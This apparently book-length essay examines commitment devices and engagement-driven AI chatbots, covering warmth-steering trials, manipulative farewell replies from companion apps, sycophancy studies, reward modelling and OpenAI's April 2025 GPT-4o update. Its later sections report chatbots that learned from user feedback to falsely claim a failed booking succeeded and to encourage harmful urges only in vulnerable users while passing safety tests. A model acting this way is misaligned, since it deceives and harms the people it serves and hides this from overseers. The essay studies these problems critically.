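In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, one of several field experiments on commitment devices, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 of its customers an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they chose. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so its only advantage was the lock, but 28.4% still opened one. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account, including the majority who turned it down, than in a comparison group. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were especially likely to open an account, which suggests that some people recognise this bias in themselves and will act on it.

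Fewer people signed up when they could lose their money. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered Filipino smokers an account into which they could pay money for six months. They got the money back if they then passed a urine test for nicotine, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 11% signed up. The offer raised the pass rate by 3 percentage points among everyone who received it, including those who refused, and a surprise test at 12 months found that the effect had lasted. If the offer didn't affect those who refused it, signing up raised a smoker's chance of passing by roughly 27 points.

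Smokers in a US trial were much less willing to join a program to quit if they had to risk their own money. In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, Halpern and colleagues (2015) offered some smokers about $800 for quitting. They offered others a similar total, but $150 of it was the smokers' own deposit, which they would lose if they didn't quit. Of those offered the plain reward, 90% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those offered the deposit plan. The deposit plan worked better among people who would have accepted either plan, but the reward produced more quitters overall because so many more people accepted it.

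People also pay for self-restraint tools that don't work. A gym membership could be a commitment device, if having paid makes a person feel that she ought to go. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) returned to their three health clubs and found that people on monthly contracts, who could cancel at any time, were 17% more likely to stay for over a year than those who had committed to a year at the start. Members waited an average of more than two months between their last visit and cancelling. A separate group of gym users expected to go 9.5 times a month on average, about twice as often as the members actually went. Members on the monthly fee would have saved an average of $600 by paying per visit. The gyms made a good profit from people's hope of self-control without having to help them achieve it.

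### Why the demand is often small

Naivety explains part of the low uptake, but even someone who knows herself well may refuse a lock. In the earlier example, a lock was worth 0.5 to Nina on an ordinary evening. Suppose that her sister is ill on one evening in ten, and that being locked out of her companion then would leave her worse off by 5. Over ten evenings, the lock gains her 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 and loses her 5, so she turns it down. If she also expects to keep to her plan unaided on six of the nine ordinary evenings, the lock gains her only 1.5. An emergency override would prevent the loss when her sister is ill, but late at night she might also use it for things that only feel like emergencies.

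Laibson (2015) argues in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* that when people are unsure what they will need, or when a commitment costs even a little to set up, demand for it can disappear even though the self-control problem remains. This account fits well with the sports bettors who wanted to bet less but set no limit because they didn't know how much they would want to bet.

High uptake can also mislead. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members contracts that would penalise them for going too rarely and, separately, contracts that would penalise them for going too often. About half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. People who accepted both can't all have been trying to correct a tendency to skip the gym, and some were probably confused or trying to please the researchers. Telling members more about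 their lack of self-control reduced demand for the contracts, perhaps because they now expected to fail and pay the penalty. If an app maker offers a strict closing time, some users may therefore choose it without needing it, and many who need it may have good reason to fear it.

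## What do people choose when a chatbot flatters, befriends or clings to them?

Warmth may supply both much of the pleasure of using an AI companion and the urge to come back, as nicotine does with cigarettes. Kirk and colleagues tested this by varying a chatbot's warmth and measuring the effects on its users over a month.

### Turning warmth up and down

They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download and alter. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. The researchers used about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a friendly, personal reply with a detached one, to find a list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's own numbers at a middle layer makes friendly replies more likely. If h stands for the model's numbers at that layer and v for the steering vector, the altered model continues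 from

h + λv

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how warm the model is. At 0, the model behaves as usual. At +1, it jokes, describes feelings and experiences of its own, and shows a personal interest in the user. At −1, it is formal and impersonal. The trials used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and mainly compared the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can override it. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner mid-conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

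Making the model warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. Some of the effects attributed to warmth in the trials may therefore be due to the model agreeing with users.

The researchers tracked the rise in relationship-seeking by having GPT-4.1 score 100 models' answers to 100 prompts. The median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with λ at 0.28.

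### Four weeks of weekday conversations

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. For each person, Kirk and colleagues randomly chose how warm the chatbot would be and whether the conversations would cover personal topics, such as health and relationships, or debates about government policy. They also varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this made little difference to most results. A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later.

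After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was from 0 to 100. The first two ratings measured liking. Once a week, they also rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, which measured wanting. Before and after the month, they answered questions about loneliness, social contact, depression, anxiety and general well-being.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell slightly with each session for the warm versions and rose slightly for the cold ones. People rated the two almost equally helpful.

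People liked the moderately warm chatbot (λ = 0.5) most, and the warmest one put some of them off. The researchers compare this with the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about robots that look nearly human.

A customer who picks a chatbot after one conversation will therefore tend to overestimate how much more she will enjoy a warm one, and a company that trains its model on first impressions will make the same mistake. But the warm versions were still rated higher after 20 sessions, though by a smaller margin, which suggests that people with a month's experience would still choose some warmth.

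### Wanting more and liking less

Participants with a warm chatbot were sadder at the end of each week than those with a cold one, by 6 points out of 100. After the month, they also rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. In the single-session trial, warmth had no clear effect on this intention a month later, so the effect seems to require repeated contact. Over the month of repeated contact, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and this feeling declined faster with the warm versions.

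Attachment was also strongest at around λ = 0.5. People's dislike of excessive warmth may stop companies from making chatbots ever friendlier, but people also become most attached at the level of warmth they like best. The median model of 2025 was still colder than that, so companies could make their models both more popular and harder to give up by continuing to make them warmer.

Kirk and colleagues then looked at how liking and wanting changed for each person.

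| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liking and wanting both rose | 45.2% |
| Liking fell and wanting rose | 23.0% |
| Liking and wanting both fell | 18.1% |
| Liking rose and wanting fell | 13.8% |

In the trial, 23% of all participants showed the pattern that researchers associate with dependence, including some who discussed policy with a cold chatbot. The researchers estimate that for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot instead, one more showed the pattern. Their results imply rates of roughly 27% for the warm, personal conversations and 18% for the cold, political ones, so most people with the pattern would probably have had it whichever chatbot they talked to.

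The classification also counts any rise or fall, however small. On average, most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and sadness about losing it is different from an urge to return to it. The 23% is an early warning sign and doesn't measure how many people become addicted.

A behavioural test also had mixed results. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye. In the month-long trial, 44% of participants said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session. But people with warm chatbots were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones.

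People were in a slightly better mood after talking with the warm versions than with the cold ones, though the difference shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. People who had discussed personal matters ended up in marginally worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy. But they were no worse off than people who had a single session, so the personal conversations may have taken time that could have gone to something more beneficial.

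Random assignment makes the comparisons between warm and cold chatbots, and between topics, good evidence of cause and effect. The comparison between one session and a month is weaker, because the researchers recruited for the two trials separately. They also paid participants £12 an hour and decided when the conversations took place, so nobody could stay until one in the morning, as Nina did, or leave for a rival product. The trial measured how people's feelings about a chatbot changed when they used it on a schedule, but not how much they would choose to use it.

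### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Stopping is easier to study when a user says she is leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that people said goodbye in between 11% and 23% of the chatbot conversations they examined, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A farewell gives the app a chance to reply before the user closes it.

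To learn how commercial apps use this chance, the researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and then say it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps and classified the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies |
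|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% for the five apps other than Flourish. Flourish is a well-being app that sold no premium features, and its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The difference fits the idea that how a company earns money affects how its chatbot behaves, but Flourish is only one app.

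The audit also can't show that the companies planned these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written as a possessive boyfriend will object to a goodbye whether or not the company wants it to. Models may also have learned clingy farewells from the fiction and conversations in their training data.

### What keeps people from leaving

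De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on 1,161 Americans. Each participant talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes and was then told to say goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and the participant could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Participants didn't know they would be paid for staying.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies or a neutral one and imagined that an app they used had sent it. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

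| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Protest that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
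| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite farewell. The hint worked best because it made people curious. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who got the hint were much more curious about what would come next than those who got a polite farewell, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

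Some of the other replies worked partly by making people angry. Angry people sent more messages but didn't stay longer, apparently because they wrote a quick rebuke and left. Others stayed to be polite. In 250 conversations the researchers read where someone wrote back after a manipulative reply, the person was courteous in 43% and repeated that they were leaving in 75%. A company that counts only messages would record a rebuke or an apology as engagement.

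A company whose companion begs or grabs gains less than a minute per goodbye, and the last column of the table suggests that it risks losing the customer. The hint held people longest and didn't raise their intention to leave. If these answers predict behaviour, competition would drive out the tactics that users recognise as manipulative but not the hint, which they hardly notice.

That is a big assumption, since participants were imagining a single goodbye. Someone who hears every night that there is one more thing to say may get tired of it, as Facebook's users eventually did with frequent notifications. The companies also don't seem to know which replies are most effective, since these hints made up only 16% of the manipulative replies in the audit, while surprise that the user was leaving so soon made up 34%.

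### The appeal of agreement

Flattery can be harder to notice than clinging because it can pass for good advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the writer was at fault, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

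The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. A random half got a version that treated their behaviour as justified, and the rest got one that treated it as unjustified. People with the agreeable version rated its answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

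Because the other chatbot took the opposite side, the 13% could reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a taste for flattery. The quarrels were also ambiguous, so the agreeable chatbot may sometimes have been right. But participants described the two chatbots as objective or fair about equally often, which suggests many didn't recognise the flattery. In an expanded version of the paper, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) told some people that the advice came from a human and others that it came from an AI. This made no clear difference to how much flattery swayed them.

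In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabeled chatbots: one that flattered them, one that challenged their views, and a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

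This is a better test of consumer demand than a rating, because people tried the alternatives before choosing. But they exchanged only three messages with each chatbot, and Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that people's initial preferences can be stronger than their lasting ones.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations about personal decisions. The flattering chatbot kept its appeal, and people felt increasingly understood by it, whereas Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood over time. The trials used different models and topics, so it isn't clear whether flattery loses its appeal more slowly than warmth or something else explains the difference.

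By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot, although they spent as much time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. They had also chosen topics where the user was considering something unwise, because flattery would matter most there. If the difference holds up, users are unlikely to trace their lower satisfaction to the chatbot, because they notice instead that their friends seem less understanding.

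### People who choose AI and people who get it anyway

Most studies of AI support either assign people a source of support or let them choose one. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one of the two for a five-minute text conversation.

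About two-thirds chose the AI, mostly because they expected it to be less judgmental. Among the 944 people in the final analysis, those who wanted the AI and got it had the best experience by a wide margin. People who wanted a human but got the AI rated it no more empathetic or enjoyable than others rated the human strangers, though they were slightly more satisfied with it. But another AI model rated the chatbot's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had chosen to talk to the chatbot.

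This is a selection effect, in which the people who use something differ from those who don't. A survey of Replika users will find more benefit than the average person would get, because people who expected little from Replika never installed it. Such surveys are therefore a poor guide to whether everyone should have an AI companion, but a better guide to the market, since a company needs to please only the people who choose its product.

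Shi and colleagues also asked participants which source they would choose next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70% chose an AI, little changed from the 68% who had wanted one to begin with. Among those who had talked to a person, the share fell from 62% to 46%. The larger shift was therefore towards people, although the researchers emphasise that using AI leads people to choose it again.

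A longer trial found a shift towards AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long experiment by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Shi and colleagues analysed how the participants' preferences changed. Among those who had to discuss personal topics, the share who would choose AI for talking about personal issues rose from 32% to 43%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 83% to 72% (they could choose both). Neither share changed much among those who discussed impersonal topics.

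These people may have formed a habit, or they may have found ChatGPT better at this than they expected. In the five-minute experiments, even people who had wanted a human thought better of AI support after trying it, so they do seem to have learned something from the experience. A preference that changes because someone has tried the product is closer to an endorsed preference than one based on a guess. But if the flattering chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial is typical, people also learn to expect more agreement than their friends will give them.

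### Loneliness after a week, a month and a year

De Freitas and colleagues report that AI companions relieved loneliness in their earlier studies, mainly because users felt heard. In one of those studies, 314 people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week.

This result is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' finding of no lasting benefit from warmth, because a conversation can make someone feel less alone that evening without changing how many friends she has. A chatbot may be better than an empty evening but worse than talking to another person, as in the experiment where texting a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. Everyone in the OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT, so its loneliness measurements allow comparisons between kinds of conversation but can't show whether people would have been lonelier without a chatbot.

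The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Americans who already used Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively, more for company or for more personal conversations tended to have lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the first survey. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link.

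Zhang and colleagues think that chatbots may be displacing human company. But the second survey measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so the data would look much the same if people had turned to chatbots because they lost friends or fell ill during the year. Chatbot use at the first survey predicted well-being a year later only through continued use, and that link was very small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

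Selection complicates this study too. Lonely people may be more likely to take up Character.AI, which would make its users look worse off even if it helped them. Only 37% of the original participants came back, mostly because many had left the website the researchers recruited from. Those who returned had started with lower well-being than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but could adjust only for those they had measured.

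A week-long experiment can show that a chatbot makes people feel better for a while, but it is too short to detect friendships fading or a habit forming. A year is long enough, but nobody has randomly assigned people to use or avoid a companion for that long. The evidence on short-term relief is therefore stronger than the evidence on long-term harm, and a company that tests a new feature for two weeks would see only the relief.

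### Impulse, enjoyment and rejection

When a chatbot hints that it has one more thing to say, it is the clearest case of exploiting a momentary impulse, because the hint delayed people without making them expect to enjoy the delay. But participants had said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the experiment didn't show anyone breaking a plan of their own. The hint also delayed them by only about 80 seconds on average. A delay like that at eleven o'clock would matter to Nina mainly if it restarted the conversation.

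Moderate warmth looks more like ordinary enjoyment. People still preferred it after 20 conversations, and the largest group in the trial liked their chatbot more as they grew more attached to it. The warmth didn't benefit their mental health, but that is only weak evidence against this, since people watch television and play cards without expecting either to cure loneliness. The lack of benefit would be a stronger objection if a company sold warmth as a treatment.

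Flattery is harder to classify. People choose it calmly, after trying other options, and can explain why they like it. Nina might well pick the flattering chatbot both in the morning and at night. But if she thinks it is giving her an impartial opinion, her choice is based on a mistake, as the sports bettors' choices were. She would need to learn that the chatbot takes nearly everyone's side.

Users also reject some of what companies offer. They disliked the warmest chatbot and said they would leave an app that begged them to stay, and 45% of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them. About a quarter of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached a year later had stopped using it. Zhang and colleagues don't report why, but the people who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were the least likely to stop. A company that loses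 users may therefore learn more about what bothers its casual customers than about what its most attached ones would choose on reflection.

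## How do users' choices enter a model's training?

Developers train chatbots on users' choices, so those choices affect chatbots well before anyone cancels a subscription. A user who taps a thumbs-up or picks the friendlier of two answers helps decide how the next version will talk to everyone.

### From a choice to a score

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company then trains the model to imitate good answers from people or other models, and afterward uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, and the training system rates the answer and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely.

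This takes far more ratings than people can supply, so developers commonly train a reward model to predict them. They show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. The reward model gives every answer a score, r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that half of people will choose A. If A scores one point higher, the prediction rises to 73%, and at two points higher it rises to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The score therefore measures how likely an answer is to win a comparison, whether people choose it because it is correct or because it flatters them.

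A thumbs-up rates only one answer, so it carries less information than a comparison between answers. But it comes from the people who use the product, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that it costs the developer nothing.

Users' choices count again when a new version is nearly ready. OpenAI runs A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their behaviour with other users'. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people use the product. Managers then decide whether to release the new version. These tests are a weak check on training that relies on user feedback, because a version that has learned to win users' approval will tend to do well in the tests too.

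### How a small preference grows

Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 10% of its answers to personal questions, and 55% of people choose a flattering answer over a plain one that is otherwise equally good. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that 55% into a lead of about 0.2 points for the flattering answer.

Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If k measures how strongly the training favours a high score over staying close to the original, the best balance under the standard penalty multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.2k).

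| Strength of optimization (k) | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% |

A slight majority preference for flattery has produced a chatbot that flatters almost everyone almost all the time. The 45% who preferred the plain answer get flattery too, because the training maximizes a score rather than matching the mix of people's tastes. A smaller preference would only delay this. If the lead were 0.1 points, doubling k would give the same result.

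Real answers also differ in accuracy and clarity, and users may not choose the flattering one if flattery makes it noticeably worse. But the assumed 55% is close to the share of participants who chose a flattering chatbot over two others in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

### Chips, salad and session length

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a platform that wanted only what is good for its users could fail them, because it would have to infer what is good for them from what they do.

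Their example is a party where a guest has eaten most of a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl. But the guest may be hoping someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. A host who goes only by how much people eat will make the mistake of refilling the chips, whether the host is kind or greedy.

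In their model, a user has a reflective side that decides whether to open the app and an impulsive side that can keep her there. Each item she reads is worth v to her until she has had enough. After each item there is a probability q that she still wants more. There is also a probability p that impulse carries her on to the next item, whether or not she has had enough. Kleinberg and his co-authors call p "moreishness". Every item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. On average,

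items read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items she wanted. The second covers those she read after she'd had enough. She gains nothing from these and loses W on each. For a chatbot, we can count each reply as an item and set W at 1.

| Version of the chatbot | v | q | p | Replies read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
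| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Spreads its help over more replies | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

All three new versions double the length of the conversation, so the developer can't tell them apart by that measure. But one doubles the benefit to the user, one slightly reduces it, and one eliminates it.

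According to a theorem in the paper, the most engaging version can be worse for users than the best one in only two ways, which the bottom two rows illustrate. Either it is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less each time. The second can happen without any impulse, as when someone has to watch a long series of instructional videos because nobody made a short one. Another result proved in the paper is more reassuring. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, a developer that maximizes engagement will come close to maximizing welfare.

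Some features make a product both better and harder to put down, and warmth may be one of them. Suppose q stays at 0.8 and each reply is worth 2 + 0.8p, so that value rises with moreishness. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the user's net benefit rises from 5 to 6. Beyond that point, her conversations keep getting longer but her net benefit falls. Just below p = 0.9, she reads nearly 14 replies and gains nothing, and if p rises any further, she stops using the chatbot. A developer that tracked only conversation length would see steady improvement until its heaviest user suddenly left.

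Counting return visits would help a little. In this model, which leaves out naivety and habit formation, the user comes back only if she expects to gain overall, so a return visit rules out the worst versions of the chatbot. But it doesn't show whether the chatbot is worth 1 or 10 to her.

The authors suggest that companies use surveys to find out which kind of product they have. If users' ratings rise with session length up to a point and then fall, the product is probably both valuable and moreish. A company could also ask users how long they had meant to stay. But minimizing regret is a poor goal, because a product that nobody opens causes no regret.

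### Training for longer conversations

The companion app Chai made conversation length its measure of success. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, explain that the company trained a reward model on labels generated automatically from users' interactions. The app then used this model to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%.

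The language model didn't have to change for this to work. Choosing among its replies can amplify a preference much as training does. If 10% of a model's replies are flattering and the reward model scores those slightly higher, an app that generates 16 replies and shows the highest-scoring one will flatter the user 81% of the time.

Chai's users may still have gained from the change. The underlying model, GPT-J, was small and often incoherent by today's standards, so many of the rejected replies were probably bad. Retention could have risen because the replies improved or because the product became harder to give up. The company also planned to repeatedly retrain both the language model and the reward model on its latest conversations.

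### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues tested whether this kind of training is safe as long as most users reward good answers. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other AI models.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the problem. After training on these ratings, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of going.

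In another setting, which resembled therapy, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some of them gave the chatbot better ratings when it encouraged them to do it. The researchers told the chatbot that these users were gullible or overdependent on it and that the rest were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or overdependent, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

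This happens because a model that can tell the two groups apart gets better ratings than one that treats them alike. The same ability can be useful. In the earlier example, it would let a chatbot flatter the 55% who like flattery and speak plainly to the rest. Both uses are forms of personalization, and a developer that looks only at ratings will see higher satisfaction in either case.

Targeted manipulation is also hard to detect. If a chatbot misbehaves with one user in fifty, its average behaviour looks fine. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When the researchers mixed safety examples into the training, the models improved on safety tests but manipulated people nearly as much. Using another AI model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to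 subtler manipulation.

The researchers built the vulnerable users to reward harmful answers and gave the chatbot clear clues about who they were. Real people give fainter clues, though a chatbot that remembers past conversations would have more of them. Commercial developers also combine user feedback with many other signals. So the experiment shows that training can teach a chatbot to target vulnerable users under these conditions, but not how often this happens in products.

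Since then, evidence from ChatGPT has shown that user feedback can make a commercial model more sycophantic, but not that the model learned to pick out vulnerable people. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. A model that flattered everyone could have contributed to these crises without targeting anyone, and some of the people might have fallen ill anyway. The investigation also reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This share is much smaller than Williams and colleagues' 2%, but it amounts to 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

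### The April 2025 update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 28 April the company had started to withdraw it.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

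Giving user feedback more weight can be enough to make flattery common, even if both signals score answers as before and the primary one still scores flattery lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.1 points below a plain one, while user feedback scores it 0.2 points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.04 points lower overall. With k at 50, the share of flattering answers then falls from 10% to 1.5%. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores 0.05 points higher, and the share rises from 10% to 58%.

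OpenAI's tests before the release mostly gave good results. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and users in A/B tests seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. But none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

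Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Managers chose to rely on encouraging data from users over the judgment of a few experts. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

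Users complained almost immediately, posting examples of the chatbot calling them geniuses and seeing potential in an idea for a café that would serve soggy cereal. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

This is weak evidence of consumers rejecting a superstimulus. The people who complained were ChatGPT's most vocal users, and the people in the A/B test had liked the same model. OpenAI acted within days, too soon to learn whether the average user would tire of the flattery and leave. Public embarrassment therefore probably did more than lost customers to end the update.

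The replacement still flattered users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the company went back to the first of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to restore an older version and lose that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so users had to take the gains and the flattery together.

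OpenAI's first report on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The promise addresses part of the problem, since a thumbs-up records only what someone thinks of an answer at the time. But the flattering version had also brought people back more often from day to day, so OpenAI would have had to wait longer or ask users something different to catch the problem.

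### Growth targets and user signals

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and better at responding to people in distress. Platformer reported that making ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement. Some users protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for subscribers. But by the time it retired the model in February 2026, only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to Fortune (2026).

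That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

Altman sent a similar memo in December, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. He called for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of such rankings, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

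The article also describes how those signals had shaped GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained on their choices. Staff called this method "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it were not much better at science or reasoning in internal tests, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena. One person who worked on the model called its effect on daily users a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

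Users may have been responding to real improvements that the science and reasoning tests didn't measure, such as clearer writing or a better understanding of their requests. But Altman's memo shows why a company would return to this method after it had gone wrong. A developer that gives up user feedback while its rivals keep it may fall behind in public rankings, as in the models where firms compete for attention.

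OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. It also said it had changed its training to stop feedback signals from becoming too powerful.

OpenAI had a business target for the number of daily users, and staff considered return visits, among other results, when choosing between versions, but none of this reporting shows that the company directly trained a model to maximize daily use. Choosing versions this way can still have a similar effect. For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them down to a handful, and then saw which versions users liked and came back to. This resembles Chai's method, except that OpenAI chose among whole models rather than individual replies. With only a few finalists, the pressure from any one choice is weak, but it builds up over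 repeated updates.

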